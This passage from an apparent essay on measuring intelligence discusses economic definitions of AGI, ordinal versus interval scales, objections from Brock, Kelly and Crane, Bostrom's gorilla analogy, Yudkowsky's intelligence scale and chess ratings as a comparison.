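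One way around the problem is to measure intelligence in money. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied it to about $100 billion in profits. Prices supply the task weights that other definitions lack, and dollars have a true zero. Brock objects that economic value depends on demand as well as ability. A translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers what clients will pay. Using prices to rank machines against people has another flaw, which is that a task counts for less in the total once a machine makes it cheap, so a system can reduce the measured value of its own abilities by being good at them.

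Brock's argument applies to every claim about how much more intelligent one system is than another, but not to claims about which ranks higher. The scratch test correctly ranks diamond above topaz even though the steps on its scale are unequal. Similarly, a system can rank above people on each of many tasks even if there is no amount by which it is more intelligent. The objection therefore does not apply to the levels of AGI, DeepMind's definition of ASI, or Bostrom's definition without the word "greatly", because none of them needs equal steps.

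Kevin Kelly, in an essay that The New Atlantis summarises, argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension. That doesn't follow, since an agent that is better than humans on every dimension is smarter on any reading of the phrase. His objection does apply to a system that is better than humans on some dimensions and worse on others, as every current system probably is.

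The philosopher Tim Crane shares the doubt about a single scale. He argues in an interview, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), that disputes about intelligence hide other disputes that people should be having. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) gives an example. Bostrom has compared people in a future with more intelligent machines to gorillas, whose fate depends on what people do. Brock replies that the comparison leaves out which capacities would give machines such power, and how they would use them against people who resist. Answering him requires rankings at particular tasks, such as persuasion or hacking, which don't require a scale of intelligence.

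Some well-known accounts of superintelligence depend on distances. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, draws a scale where the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between the idiot and a chimpanzee, and suggests there is plenty of room above Einstein. His scale measures differences in brain design. All people have the same brain parts, so a small gap between the idiot and Einstein is plausible on that measure, but a small difference in design can make a large difference in ability.

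Chess does have a rating scale, and humans span a wide range of it. Carlsen, rated 2840, is 1,440 points above a club player rated 1400. Stockfish is only about 810 points above Carlsen, if the human and engine rating lists are compared at face value. But chess has a ceiling not far above Stockfish, and other tasks may leave much more room above the best people.
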